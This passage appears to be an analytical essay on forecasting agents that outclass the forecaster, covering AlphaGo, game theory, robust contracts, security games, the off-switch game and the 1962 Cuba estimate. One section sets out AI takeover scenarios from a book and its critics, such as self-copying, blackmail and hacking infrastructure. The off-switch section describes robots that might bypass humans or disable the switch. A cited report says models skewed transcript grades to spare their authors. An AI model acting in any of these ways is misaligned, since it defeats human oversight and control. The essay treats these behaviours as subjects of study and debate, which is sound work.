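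### AlphaGo's move 37 and its later mistakes

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which professionals usually consider too high for that kind of move so early in the game. An English-language commentator at first thought the move was a mistake, and Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. As the game went on, the stone turned out to be well placed, and AlphaGo won.

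David Silver, who led the project, said afterwards that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at one in ten thousand. People often quote this figure as a measure of how surprising the move was. To judge whether the program had broken down, a spectator needed to estimate how likely a working AlphaGo was to play the move. Using the figure for humans would have led him to greatly overestimate the chance of a fault.

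In the fourth game, Lee was behind when he played move 78, wedging a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre of the board. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake, and that the program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% until the estimate collapsed around move 87. Anyone relying on AlphaGo's own confidence would have been misled for several moves. AlphaGo then made a series of very bad moves, up to about move 101, and eventually resigned.

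A common explanation is that AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Once every sensible move looked likely to lose, its search could favour a move that worked only if Lee overlooked an obvious reply. Lee saw the replies, and each exchange left AlphaGo worse off.

A spectator who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo whenever it did something strange would have misjudged the fourth game. Professionals could judge the strange moves in that game better than they could judge move 37. The value of move 37 depended on how a largely empty board would fill up over the next hundred moves, which nobody could calculate. In the fourth game, professionals could immediately see Lee's correct reply to several of the bad moves and work out what AlphaGo would lose. They therefore had equally good reason to withhold judgement on move 37 and to lower their forecast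 when AlphaGo began making moves that lost points in the fourth game.

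## What the agent's success means for everyone else

The lower bound is on the agent's utility, so Bob has to know how his own result depends on Alice's before he can tell what her success means for him. Let *W* be the utility of the outcome according to Bob's goal, on the same 0-to-1 scale as *U*.

If Alice wants exactly what Bob wants, *W* equals *U*, and the lower bound on her expected utility is also a lower bound on his. This is why 0.80 was a forecast about Bob's own flight. The match has to be close, since Alice's slight dislike of the ring road was enough to lower his chance to 0.725.

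In a zero-sum conflict, *W* is 1 − *U*, and the rule puts an upper limit on Bob's result:

E[*W*] ≤ 1 − *v*

Each better plan he finds for an opponent lowers the upper limit on his own chance of success. Suppose Alice wants him to miss his flight. The bridge makes him late with probability 0.275 and the ring road with probability 0.20, so his chance of catching the flight is at most 0.725. If he then realises that she could park by the roadside until the plane has left, *v* rises to 1 and his chance falls to zero.

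Most people's goals are neither identical nor directly opposed. Suppose Alice is a taxi driver who cares only about her takings. Bob can expect her to earn at least as much as he would with her taxi, but she might do it by taking the longest road she knows. Her lower bound implies nothing about his flight until something links the two results. Either of these links would do, if it holds for every outcome, with *k* and *λ* fixed and *λ* above zero:

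- If *W* ≥ *k* + *λU*, then E[*W*] ≥ *k* + *λv*.
- If *W* ≤ *k* − *λU*, then E[*W*] ≤ *k* − *λv*.

Bob can create a link of the first kind with a tip. Suppose Alice can't take more than 30 in fares that morning, and Bob promises her 100 if he catches his flight. Her takings are at most 30 + 100*W*, so *W* is at least (takings − 30)/100. If she took the ring road for a fare of 20, she could expect 20 + 0.80 × 100 = 100. Whatever she does should earn her at least that on average, so Bob's chance of catching his flight is at least 0.70.

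### What a player can secure

In a conflict, how well Alice's plans work depends on what Bob does, so Bob would have to forecast his own behaviour to calculate *v*. Game theorists avoid this with maximin. They find the worst result the opponent could inflict on each plan, then pick the plan whose worst result is best.

Suppose Alice has a flight of her own to catch and Bob wants her to miss it. He can obstruct one of the two roads. Her chances of catching the flight are:

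| | Bob obstructs the bridge | Bob obstructs the ring road |
|---|---|---|
| Alice takes the bridge | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Alice takes the ring road | 0.80 | 0.35 |

If Bob can anticipate Alice's choice, the ring road is safer for her, but it guarantees her only a 0.35 chance of catching the flight. She does better by choosing at random. If she takes the bridge with probability 0.375 and the ring road otherwise, her chance is 0.575 whichever road he obstructs. She can't guarantee a better chance, because Bob can keep it at 0.575 by tossing a coin to decide which road to obstruct. So if Alice is competent, his chance of making her miss the flight is at most 0.425, and he can work this out without predicting her route.

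An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are each a best reply to the other, so it gives each player at least the maximin payoff. If Alice were getting less than 0.575, she could do better by switching to her random choice, which gives her 0.575 whatever Bob does. Her current strategy would not be a best reply.

This argument doesn't depend on the conflict being zero-sum. For zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two players' guarantees add up to everything at stake, as 0.575 and 0.425 do here. Neither player can then get more than their own guarantee in equilibrium. When the players' interests conflict only partly, both may get much more, so Bob can't work out what will be left for him from what Alice can secure.

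Maximin also protects the weaker side, provided that side can find its maximin strategy. Bob's coin guarantees him 0.425 however clever Alice is. He can also find a perfect strategy for tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows one for chess.

The rule gives Bob only a loose upper limit on his expected score against Kasparov. In Kasparov's seat, Bob would be playing someone exactly as good as himself, so the best plan he can find should earn about half the points. Kasparov should do at least as well, so Bob's own expected score is at most about 0.5.

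### Paying an agent whose options are unknown

Economists have studied how an employer can link an agent's result to her own when she can't see what the agent does. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers an employer, called the principal, who knows only some of the agent's possible actions. She has no probabilities for the others, so she judges each contract by the worst result it could lead to.

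Suppose Bob is the principal and Alice is the agent. Bob knows of one action Alice can take, which yields an expected output of 100 and costs her 20 in effort. If he lets her keep half the output, this action is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to her. She will choose a different action only if it is worth at least 30 to her. The cost of effort can't be negative, so her expected pay from that action must also be at least 30. Since her pay is half the output, the expected output is at least 60, and Bob expects to keep at least 30.

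If her share is *α* instead of a half, she can secure 100*α* − 20. Bob receives (1 − *α*)/*α* for every unit she is paid, so as long as she can secure something, his guarantee is:

(1 − *α*)/*α* × (100*α* − 20) = 120 − 100*α* − 20/*α*

A small share gives Alice little reason to produce anything, but a large one gives away most of what she produces. Bob's guarantee is highest where its slope, −100 + 20/*α*², is zero, which happens at *α* = √0.2, or about 0.447. The guarantee is then about 30.6, compared with 23.3 at a share of 0.3 and 21.4 at 0.7. In general, for a known action with expected output *y* and cost *c*, the best share is √(*c*/*y*) and the guarantee is (√*y* − √*c*)².

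Carroll proves that no other contract based on output gives a better guarantee. A bonus, for example, can leave Bob with nothing. Suppose the known action always produces 100, and Bob pays Alice 50 if output reaches 50 and nothing otherwise. She can again secure 30. But if she finds a free way to produce exactly 50, she will take it, and Bob will owe her the whole 50.

Carroll starts from any contract with a positive guarantee and finds a linear inequality between the two payoffs from which the guarantee follows. He replaces the contract with one that makes the inequality an equality. The new contract pays Alice at least as much at every output level, so she can secure at least as much as before, and Bob's guarantee doesn't fall. If the new contract includes a fixed payment, Bob can drop it and gain that amount, because it doesn't affect which action she prefers.

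Under a linear contract, an unknown action that raises the agent's pay also raises the principal's share, but one that raises only her pay minus her costs can leave the principal worse off. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, overlooks this difference when it states that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal. Suppose Alice keeps half the output and discovers a free action that yields 61. She switches to it because she would keep 30.5, which is more than the 30 she now keeps after costs. Bob's share falls from 50 to 30.5, which is still more than the 30 he was guaranteed. Since one such discovery can bring him close to that minimum, his guarantee would be no higher if he knew that she had at most one option he hadn't thought of.

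Carroll's proof assumes that the agent does not choose an action worse than the known one. This is the lower bound again, with pay minus effort as *U* and the known action as Bob's best plan. If Alice might overrate a worthless project and choose it, Bob could end up with nothing. Carroll also assumes that Bob and Alice agree about the risks of each action, so it doesn't matter whose probabilities are used.

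The link between Alice's payoff and Bob's also breaks if she can gain from actions that produce nothing for him. Carroll warns that the model doesn't suit cases where the agent might steal all the output. If the possible private gain is smaller, we can add its maximum to the cost of the known action. A maximum of 40, for example, raises that cost from 20 to 60. Bob then has to give Alice a share of about 0.775, and his guarantee drops to about 5.1. If she could gain 80 or more, no contract guarantees him anything.

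Later work affects how strongly the theorem supports sharing output. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) gives a second version, in which the principal knows every action's cost and expected output but not how the output varies. Linear contracts again have the best worst case. But according to the survey, their shortfall from the optimal contract grows, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of actions.

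Carroll's contract is also the best only among contracts that aren't randomized. The unknown options that would hurt Bob most depend on the share he offers, so he can improve his guarantee by choosing the share at random. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) shows that the improvement can be arbitrarily large, even if he knows only one useful action.

### Winning a conflict and having one

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this kind of forecast in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, it will kill everyone. They distinguish "hard calls" about how events will unfold from "easy calls" about where they will end, and they count human extinction as an easy call (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025).

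On the book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* repeats Yudkowsky's old point about Kasparov, using the chess program Stockfish 17 instead, and extends it to AIs that act in the real world. The smarter such an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it was steering towards.

That is a forecast of *U* alone. In chess, we can also infer the opponent's result, because under the rules one player's win is the other's loss. For a superintelligence, we need a separate argument about how its success would affect us. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs will develop goals that conflict with ours and that a superintelligence would win the conflict. Someone who is only 50% sure there would be a conflict, and 95% sure the superintelligence would win it, should put the probability of our losing one at 0.475.

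Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* examines only the second premise. It sets aside what AIs might want and supposes that people had, "for some weird reason", built AIs that had human-like planning and research abilities and coordinated to overthrow humanity. It concludes that we would be in trouble.

### Would it win?

Part of the case for the capability premise fits the lower bound well. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete us. It could copy itself almost instantly, while a human takes about twenty years to grow up, and it could think much faster and never need a break. A forecaster can work out what capable people might do in that position, such as earn or steal money, pay or blackmail others to act for them, and break into the systems that control infrastructure. As evidence that an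 AI could raise money, their book mentions a chatbot with an account on X that asked for funds and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.

But the bound is only as high as the best plan the forecaster can find, and he would have to be nearly sure that plan would work to be as confident as Yudkowsky and Soares are in their book. They expect the AI to use technology that we don't know is possible, and compare us to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. They may be right, but their argument relies on more than the lower bound. We are nearly certain that Stockfish would beat us because it has beaten people in many games, but there is no comparable record of conflicts between a superintelligence and humanity.

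Chess players also start with equal forces, and *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* objects that DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero was superhuman only in games like this. It puts AlphaZero's strength at about 3500 on the Elo rating scale and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. A human champion is rated around 2800, so on these figures a head start of three and a half pawns would make the game even. That is less than a rook, which is conventionally worth five pawns. The conversion is rough, but people would control the power stations, factories and armies at the start of a conflict with AI, which is a considerable head start. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the AI could improve its position before anyone noticed a conflict.

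An AI also would not have to be better than people at everything to beat them. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a drawn chess position that an engine judged to be winning because one side had more pieces. Stockfish still easily beats any human. Its weakness helps only an opponent who can steer the game into such a position.

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier objects that they assume a single superintelligence that no other system can monitor or counter. She thinks this assumption depends on a fast takeoff (a sharp jump from subhuman to superhuman ability), which the book's introduction covers in two sentences. Yudkowsky responded that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Collier disagrees because she thinks gradual progress would give people more than one chance to get things right.

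Her point about a single AI matters even if each AI is far more capable than we are. With several AIs that have different goals, one AI's loss might benefit another AI or us, so the upper limit from the two-player case no longer applies. We still wouldn't be safe, because the AIs could cooperate against us or ruin us while fighting one another.

### Would there be a conflict?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect AIs to be malicious. They argue that training rewards behaviour and doesn't directly determine what the AI comes to want. Evolution favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, which gave them a taste for sugar. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. An AI that learned to please people in training might end up wanting something that has little to do with their welfare. It could then harm people as people harm orangutans, by using the land they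 live on for something else.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the reasons for expecting such a conflict before disputing them. Most goals give an agent an incentive to control everything, and even values close to ours might lead to a future that contains almost nothing we care about. Destructive goals can also be useful for a while. An AI that only wanted to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well until it was powerful enough to pursue revenue at society's expense.

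Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that the book never establishes that a capable AI must want anything. The reviewer has since added evidence against his own objection, taken from a report by the AI company Anthropic in which models graded transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when a negative grade would get the transcript's author "punished", but only 3% of the time when a positive grade would. Their grades clearly depended on the consequences for someone else, which is some evidence of a preference about outcomes. But wanting to spare someone a punishment is very different from having a goal that requires getting rid of people.

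Collier questions whether AI goals will be as alien as the book suggests. The most capable systems learn from text written by people, and when they have acted against users' interests, the motives have been easy to understand. For example, chatbots flatter users because flattery keeps people using the product. She also notes that Yudkowsky already expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AIs by hand, so the way today's systems learn can't be his main reason. This weakens the book's use of current systems as evidence, though he could have reached the right conclusion before that evidence existed.

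Even an AI with quite different goals might prefer trade to war. *Comparative advantage and AI* argues that parties usually fail to trade because they can't coordinate, not because one is more powerful. For example, we would make agreements with mosquitoes if we could. But the same discussion also gives a reason to doubt that this would save them, which is that we may wipe out mosquitoes once we are able to, even if they could trade.

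The principle of comparative advantage holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Each ends up better off than without trade, but one may still have too little to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives the example of horses, which people still keep for entertainment but in far smaller numbers than before the car. The principle also assumes that each side keeps what it owns unless it agrees to sell. An AI that could take our land and energy would compare trading with taking, not with going without. Carroll's guarantee fails for the same reason when the agent can steal the output.

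Many critics accept that the danger is serious but not that extinction is nearly certain. *Book Review*, which is otherwise sympathetic to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would add "probably" before "dies" in the book's title. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%. Defenders of the book don't call today's safety research irrelevant, but they say it will be insufficient. MacAskill asks how they can be so confident, when researchers may have help from AI systems about as capable as people and might gain time by controlling those systems or making deals with them.

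Before MacAskill set out these views, the reply's author had discussed them with another critic of the book. From what he heard, MacAskill seemed to agree with MIRI on most of its main concerns, including that a slowdown would be good in principle and that AI companies are behaving irresponsibly. He thought this agreement mattered far more than whether the risk of extinction is 20–50% or much higher. This is a reasonable view of government policy, since a 20% chance of extinction would justify drastic measures. But it doesn't defend the claim that extinction is an easy call. Predicting that Stockfish will beat an amateur is an easy call because hardly anyone would put its chance of losing at even 1%.

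## What happens to the forecast when the agent may be less capable

The lower bound depends on the reasoner as much as on the agent. As Bob comes to understand more than Alice does, she stops being a Vingean agent to him in Demski's sense, and the bound no longer holds.

Suppose Alice is driving to the airport to catch a flight. Bob and Carol are at home, and each wants to forecast whether she will make it. Neither Alice nor Carol knows whether the bridge is open, but Bob listens to the traffic news every morning. Alice takes the ring road, which gives her a 0.80 chance. Carol's best plan is also worth 0.80, so her bound is correct. Bob's best plan uses the news and is worth 0.905, so his bound is too high.

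Bob hardly needs the bound in this case, because he can see that Alice will take the ring road and forecast 0.80 from that. He has more trouble when he has reason to doubt her ability but can't predict what she will do.

The forecaster can assume less about the agent. The commenter on Arbital who objected that few arguments depend on efficiency would start by assuming only that an AI's beliefs are efficient relative to an average college graduate. A bound based on that assumption is safer but lower, because the graduate can't find such good plans.

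### Putting a probability on competence

Bob can also keep his own best plan as the standard and allow for some chance that Alice falls short of it. Let *q* be the probability that she is competent, meaning that the bound holds for her, and let *u* be the utility he expects if she isn't. Then:

E[*U*] ≥ *q* × *v* + (1 − *q*) × *u*

If Bob is 90% sure that Alice is a competent driver, and an incompetent one would get him to his flight with probability 0.3, his lower bound is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75. If he had no idea how badly an incompetent driver might do, he would have to set *u* to 0, and the bound would be 0.72.

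Bob may have much less confidence in Alice after she does something odd, as in the calculation about the unmarked lane. Another commenter on Arbital says that when Google Maps seems to be sending you somewhere stupid, there is about a 40% chance that it is. If Bob thought the same about Alice, *q* would be 0.6 and his bound would be only 0.60.

He can also learn how competent Alice is from her results. Suppose he starts at *q* = 0.9, and a competent Alice, who knows whether the bridge is open, gets him to his flight with probability 0.905. If he misses one flight, *q* falls to 0.55, because an incompetent driver is more than seven times as likely to make him miss it. If he then catches the next two, *q* rises to 0.79 and then 0.92.

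### Whether to let her drive

To decide who should drive, Bob has to compare Alice with himself. His own plan, the ring road, is worth 0.80. Letting her drive is better if:

*q* × 0.905 + (1 − *q*) × 0.30 > 0.80

This is true when *q* is above 0.50/0.605, or about 0.83. He should therefore hand her the keys when *q* is 0.9, but take them back after one missed flight, because *q* is then below 0.83.

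The 0.905 in this calculation is an estimate of how well a competent Alice does, and it depends on his belief that she knows about the bridge. The lower bound is only 0.80. If he uses that instead, and an incompetent driver would do worse than he would, the left side is below 0.80 for every *q* below 1. So the bound alone doesn't justify handing over if he has any doubt about her competence. It guarantees only that a competent Alice does at least as well as he does, which gives him no guaranteed gain to offset the risk. He needs a reason to think she does better, such as her record or something she knows.

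The threshold is very sensitive to how much better a competent Alice would be. If she got him there with probability 0.82, he would have to be 96% sure that she was competent. The threshold is less sensitive to how bad an incompetent driver would be. It is 0.88 when *u* is 0 and 0.66 when *u* is 0.6.

Bob can lower the threshold by staying alert in the passenger seat. Suppose that if Alice is incompetent, he has an even chance of noticing early enough to take the wheel and get his usual 0.80. An incompetent Alice is then worth 0.55 to him instead of 0.30, and he needs to be only about 70% sure that she is competent. This assumes that he never mistakes a competent Alice's shortcut for a wrong turn and takes the wheel.

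### Overrating an opponent

When Alice is Bob's opponent, overrating her may do him little harm. In the earlier conflict over the two roads, Bob's coin toss guaranteed him a 0.425 chance of making her miss her flight. If she is a poor player who always takes the ring road, the coin still gives him 0.425, though he could have had 0.65 by always obstructing that road. By overrating her, he misses a possible gain of 0.225 but never falls below his guarantee. Underrating her is riskier, because if he always obstructs the ring road and she works this out, she takes the bridge and his chance drops to 0.05.

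This protection comes from playing the maximin strategy in a zero-sum game. Kasparov was also playing a zero-sum game when he resigned in a drawn position, and he lost half a point because of his high opinion of Deep Blue. In games that are not zero-sum, an opponent's mistake can hurt both sides, so relying on the opponent to choose well can be dangerous.

Suppose a guard has to protect two targets but can stand at only one. She covers target 1 with probability *c* and target 2 otherwise. An attacker knows *c* but not where she is today. If he attacks a target she isn't covering, he gains 5 and she loses 2 at target 1, or he gains 4 and she loses 10 at target 2. If she is there, neither gains or loses anything.

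Attacking target 1 is worth 5(1 − *c*) to him and attacking target 2 is worth 4*c*, so a competent attacker prefers target 1 as long as *c* is below 5/9. Her expected losses are:

| Probability of covering target 1 | Loss if he attacks target 1 | Loss if he attacks target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 1/6 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

With *c* = 1/2, she loses 1 to a competent attacker but 5 to one who picks target 2 by mistake. With *c* = 1/6, she loses 1.67 either way. If the attacker makes a mistake with probability *m*, her expected loss at *c* = 1/2 is 1 + 4*m*, which is more than 1.67 once *m* exceeds 1/6.

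If she were certain of facing a perfect attacker, she would set *c* just short of 5/9, where her loss is only 0.89. But at 5/9 the two targets are worth the same to him, so even a tiny misjudgement could lead him to attack target 2, where she would lose 5.56. *Beyond Best Response* (2026), a paper on protecting computer networks, argues that such ties are a fundamental feature of strategies designed for perfect attackers. It finds that small changes in how the defender allocates her resources can make her much safer from an attacker's errors.

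Attackers are also more likely to make a mistake when it lowers their expected utility only a little. A common model of this, called quantal response, gives each option a probability proportional to e^(*λU*), where *U* is the option's expected utility for the person choosing. With *λ* = 0 he chooses at random, and as *λ* grows he gets closer to always choosing the best option. If *λ* is 0.55, a value estimated from the experiments below, the attacker picks target 2 with probability 0.43 when *c* is 1/2, and the guard's expected loss is 2.73. When *c* is 1/6, the probability falls to 0.13 and the expected loss to 1.67.

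### Experiments with human attackers

In August 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling its security patrols with a program called ARMOR. The program's algorithm, DOBSS, finds the best random schedule against attackers who have watched the guards and choose perfectly. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) tested DOBSS on 218 people, who played the attacker in 2,960 games modelled on the airport. DOBSS did substantially worse than a new method that allowed for imprecise choices and for people's tendency to misjudge probabilities. In some cases it also did worse than simple baselines such as maximin or guarding everything equally often.

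Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) ran a larger experiment in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*. Online workers chose one of eight gates to attack, knowing that guards were protecting three of them. For each gate, they could see the probability that it had a guard, the reward for success and the penalty for getting caught. Seven sets of rewards and penalties, with ten guard schedules for each, made 70 games, and between 80 and 91 people played each game.

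On average, 67% of the players did not attack the gate that a perfectly rational attacker would have chosen. Schedules based on quantal response did statistically significantly better than DOBSS in six of the seven sets, and better than maximin in all seven. Maximin generally had the best worst case, but it sacrificed too much average performance.

The results for one of these games show how DOBSS can fail. DOBSS had set the guard probabilities so that all eight gates were worth about the same to an attacker, between 1.6 and 1.7 points. If every attacker had broken this near-tie by choosing the gate that was best for the defender, as DOBSS assumes, the defender would have gained about 2.7 points per game. Only 23% of the players chose that gate. Another 36% chose the gate that was worst for the defender, which offered a reward of just 2 but had a guard only 7% of the time. The defender lost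 about 1.6 points on average. The maximin schedule would have limited the loss to about 0.6, whichever gate people chose.

Quantal response was no better than perfect rationality at predicting the single gate a player would attack, because under both models the most likely choice is the gate with the highest expected utility. It was much better at predicting how the choices would spread across all eight gates, and the defender needed that prediction to decide how much to protect the less likely ones.

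These players were online workers, and trained attackers might choose better. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, therefore recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The experts were somewhat more rational, with an estimated *λ* of 0.91 compared with 0.77 for online workers. But a schedule based on a modified quantal response model still did better than DOBSS in all 22 sets of payoffs, and the difference was statistically significant in 19.

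A defender who allows for the attacker's mistakes can still model them incorrectly. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues proposed MATCH, a method that limits the defender's loss from a mistake to a fixed multiple of the attacker's loss, without modeling the attacker's errors. If the multiple is 1, the guard with two targets should choose *c* = 1/3. The attacker then loses 2 by attacking target 2, because it is worth only 1.33 to him and target 1 is worth 3.33, and the guard loses an extra 2.

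In tests with more than 100 sets of payoffs, MATCH did better than the original quantal response model. Nguyen and colleagues then changed the model so that attackers weigh the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty separately, instead of combining them into an expected value. Against online workers, this version significantly outperformed MATCH in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and lost in one. Against the experts it won six and lost three, though its weights were still those learned from online workers. So modeling the attacker's errors helps the defender if the model is accurate, but an inaccurate model may leave the defender worse off than having none.

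The stakes in these experiments were small. Players in the main study by Yang and colleagues received 50 cents plus an average bonus of $1.45, and real attackers may differ from them in important ways. The experiments are good evidence that a defender shouldn't count on perfect choices, even from professionals, but weaker evidence for any particular value of *λ*. *Beyond Best Response* takes its values of *λ* from studies of physical security, uses them to model attackers on computer networks, and describes its absolute improvements as modest.

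### A machine that doubts a person

A machine can have the same kind of doubt about a person. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) considered a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out a planned action without waiting for the human's approval, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

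Suppose the action is worth +2 to the human with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise. If the robot acts at once, it expects 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. A human who never errs would allow the action only if it was good, so waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth:

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 2 − 0.4 × *e* × 2 = 1.2 − 2*e*

So waiting is better than acting only if *e* is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the action is bad. In general, when the stakes are equal on both sides, a robot that leans towards acting should defer exactly when the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

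Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide, and that it strictly gains if the action might be good or bad. They point out that this is exactly like the theorem about free information, because the human's decision tells the robot whether the action is worth taking. The argument works only if the human's decision depends on the action's value. If the off switch were pressed at random, waiting would never be better than both acting and switching off.

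A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human and loses 2*e* by waiting for an imperfect one. It would therefore bypass anybody who might make a mistake, however rarely. That is reasonable if the robot does know better. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain would also bypass a sensible adult.

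The paper also models people who mostly err when little is at stake, using the same formula as quantal response. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is:

*σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × P(the human overrules the robot's best guess)

Here *s* is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. Waiting is therefore more attractive when the robot is uncertain and the user responds strongly to the action's value, and less attractive when the robot clearly prefers one option and the user often overrules that preference. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

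The designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.9 that the action is good, the human errs with probability 0.2, and the designer makes the robot act as if the probability were 0.6. The robot then waits, but at a probability of 0.9, waiting is worth 1.4 and acting is worth 1.6. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss from excessive uncertainty grew as the robot had more actions to choose from. In their model, the human is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. They warn that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

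### The Cuba estimate of September 1962

On 19 September 1962, the United States Intelligence Board approved an estimate of the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. It concluded that the build-up was mainly meant to protect Fidel Castro's government and that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put medium- or intermediate-range nuclear missiles on the island. The analysts recognised that such missiles would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage. But they thought Soviet leaders understood that an offensive base might provoke an American intervention and so defeat their purpose. They also thought the risk would be inconsistent with Soviet policy. On 14 October, a spy plane photographed the missile sites.

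CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* ranks this estimate among the greatest blunders of its kind in the history of American intelligence. Kent, who headed the office responsible for it, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), writing that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

The analysts had ruled out an action because they could see a better one. Sending defensive weapons would protect Castro at little risk, while sending missiles might bring on the invasion that the Soviet Union wanted to prevent. A Soviet leadership that was instrumentally efficient relative to the analysts would not have sent the missiles. Kent writes that such forecasts assume a foreign leader is in his right mind, can't decide on a whim without consulting advisers, knows his country's traditions and interests, and is well informed. These assumptions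 had supported hundreds of correct estimates, but Kent thought no method could foresee exactly when an opponent was about to make a dramatic mistake.

Kent's defence is strongest on the evidence his analysts had. A later review by the CIA's inspector general found only eight reports that could be related to offensive missiles, and none had arrived before the analysts finished the estimate. Kent thought at most three of the eight should have made anyone stop and think. He also argued that events had partly vindicated his analysts, because they had correctly judged how the United States would react while Khrushchev had misjudged it.

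But this was also a reason to doubt the forecast. The analysts probably knew the American mood better than anyone in Moscow, so they had little reason to assume that Soviet leaders were at least as well informed about it. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, criticises the analysts for never testing the assumption that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. According to Smith, Khrushchev expected that the United States would not dare to act against the missiles once they were operational. The plan could therefore have looked sensible to him even though it looked like a blunder in Washington. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had argued on 10 August that the Soviet Union would take the risk.

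Kent also rejected the opposite approach, assuming that an opponent will do the worst he can, because policymakers would either stop listening to such warnings or be frightened into a bad decision. He has a point, but the analysts could have allowed for a Soviet mistake without predicting one. Suppose they had been 80% sure that Soviet leaders judged the American reaction the same way the analysts did, and had put the probability of missiles at 2% if the leaders did and 40% if they didn't. The overall probability would have been 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.40, or about 10%, and five-sixths of it would have come from the possibility that Soviet leaders judged the reaction differently.

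Even a 10% chance of missiles would have deserved attention, because a Soviet misjudgement could be disastrous for both countries, much as the attacker's mistake harms both him and the guard. The estimate would also have directed that attention to what Soviet leaders believed about the United States. Smith suggests that if the analysts had questioned their assumption about this, the US government might have told the Soviet Union explicitly how strongly it felt about Castro, though he thinks it debatable whether that would have changed Khrushchev's mind.

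## Errors that people can see in programs that outplay them

Kent's analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wouldn't make a mistake that was visible from Washington. That kind of assumption can be wrong even about an agent that is clearly better on average than the people watching it, because it can still make errors that they can foresee. Alice made such an error in the invented example where she drove to the old terminal, and there are real examples from companies, Go programs and chess programs.

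Arbital's article on efficiency describes instrumentally efficient agents as unknown outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe. Chess programs were already far stronger than any human player, but a move that looked like a mistake could still be one. People therefore still listened when a strong player claimed to have found a better move.

### Companies

Arbital rejects the claim that large companies are already superintelligences, partly because companies persist in mistakes that many investors can see. It adds that if a company were efficient at whatever it was paid to do, a customer could get the best nuclear plant anyone can imagine just by writing a contract that rewarded a good design. Standard economics gives no reason to expect this. Share prices are hard to beat as forecasts, but markets don't choose between strategies, and nobody has found a way to make them design a reactor.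 Companies could at least let their employees bet on the results of different decisions, but most don't.

Whether the lower bound holds for a company depends on which plans the forecaster counts. Suppose a company makes a profit of 100 a year, and an investor who made all its decisions himself would make 60. If *v* is 60, the bound holds easily. But the investor can see that closing one factory would add 5. If he counts the plan "do whatever the managers do, but close the factory", *v* is 105 and the company's profit falls short of it.

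An observer who can foresee even one of an agent's errors can always describe an amended plan like this, even if the agent is much better than him overall. To be efficient relative to him, the agent would have to do at least as well as these amended plans, and not only the plans he could carry out alone. The managers would do well to follow the amended plan, but what it would earn is a poor forecast of what the company will earn.

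### Does the case for danger need efficiency?

The commenter who objected that few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency was defending the comparison with companies. The commenter thinks that neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind when a system goes from being smarter than us in some ways to being smarter in every way, and that crossing this threshold mainly affects how hard it is for people to do anything useful. The commenter even thinks the safety problem is easier if an AI is assumed to be smarter in every way, presumably because its designers could then rely on it not to do anything stupid.

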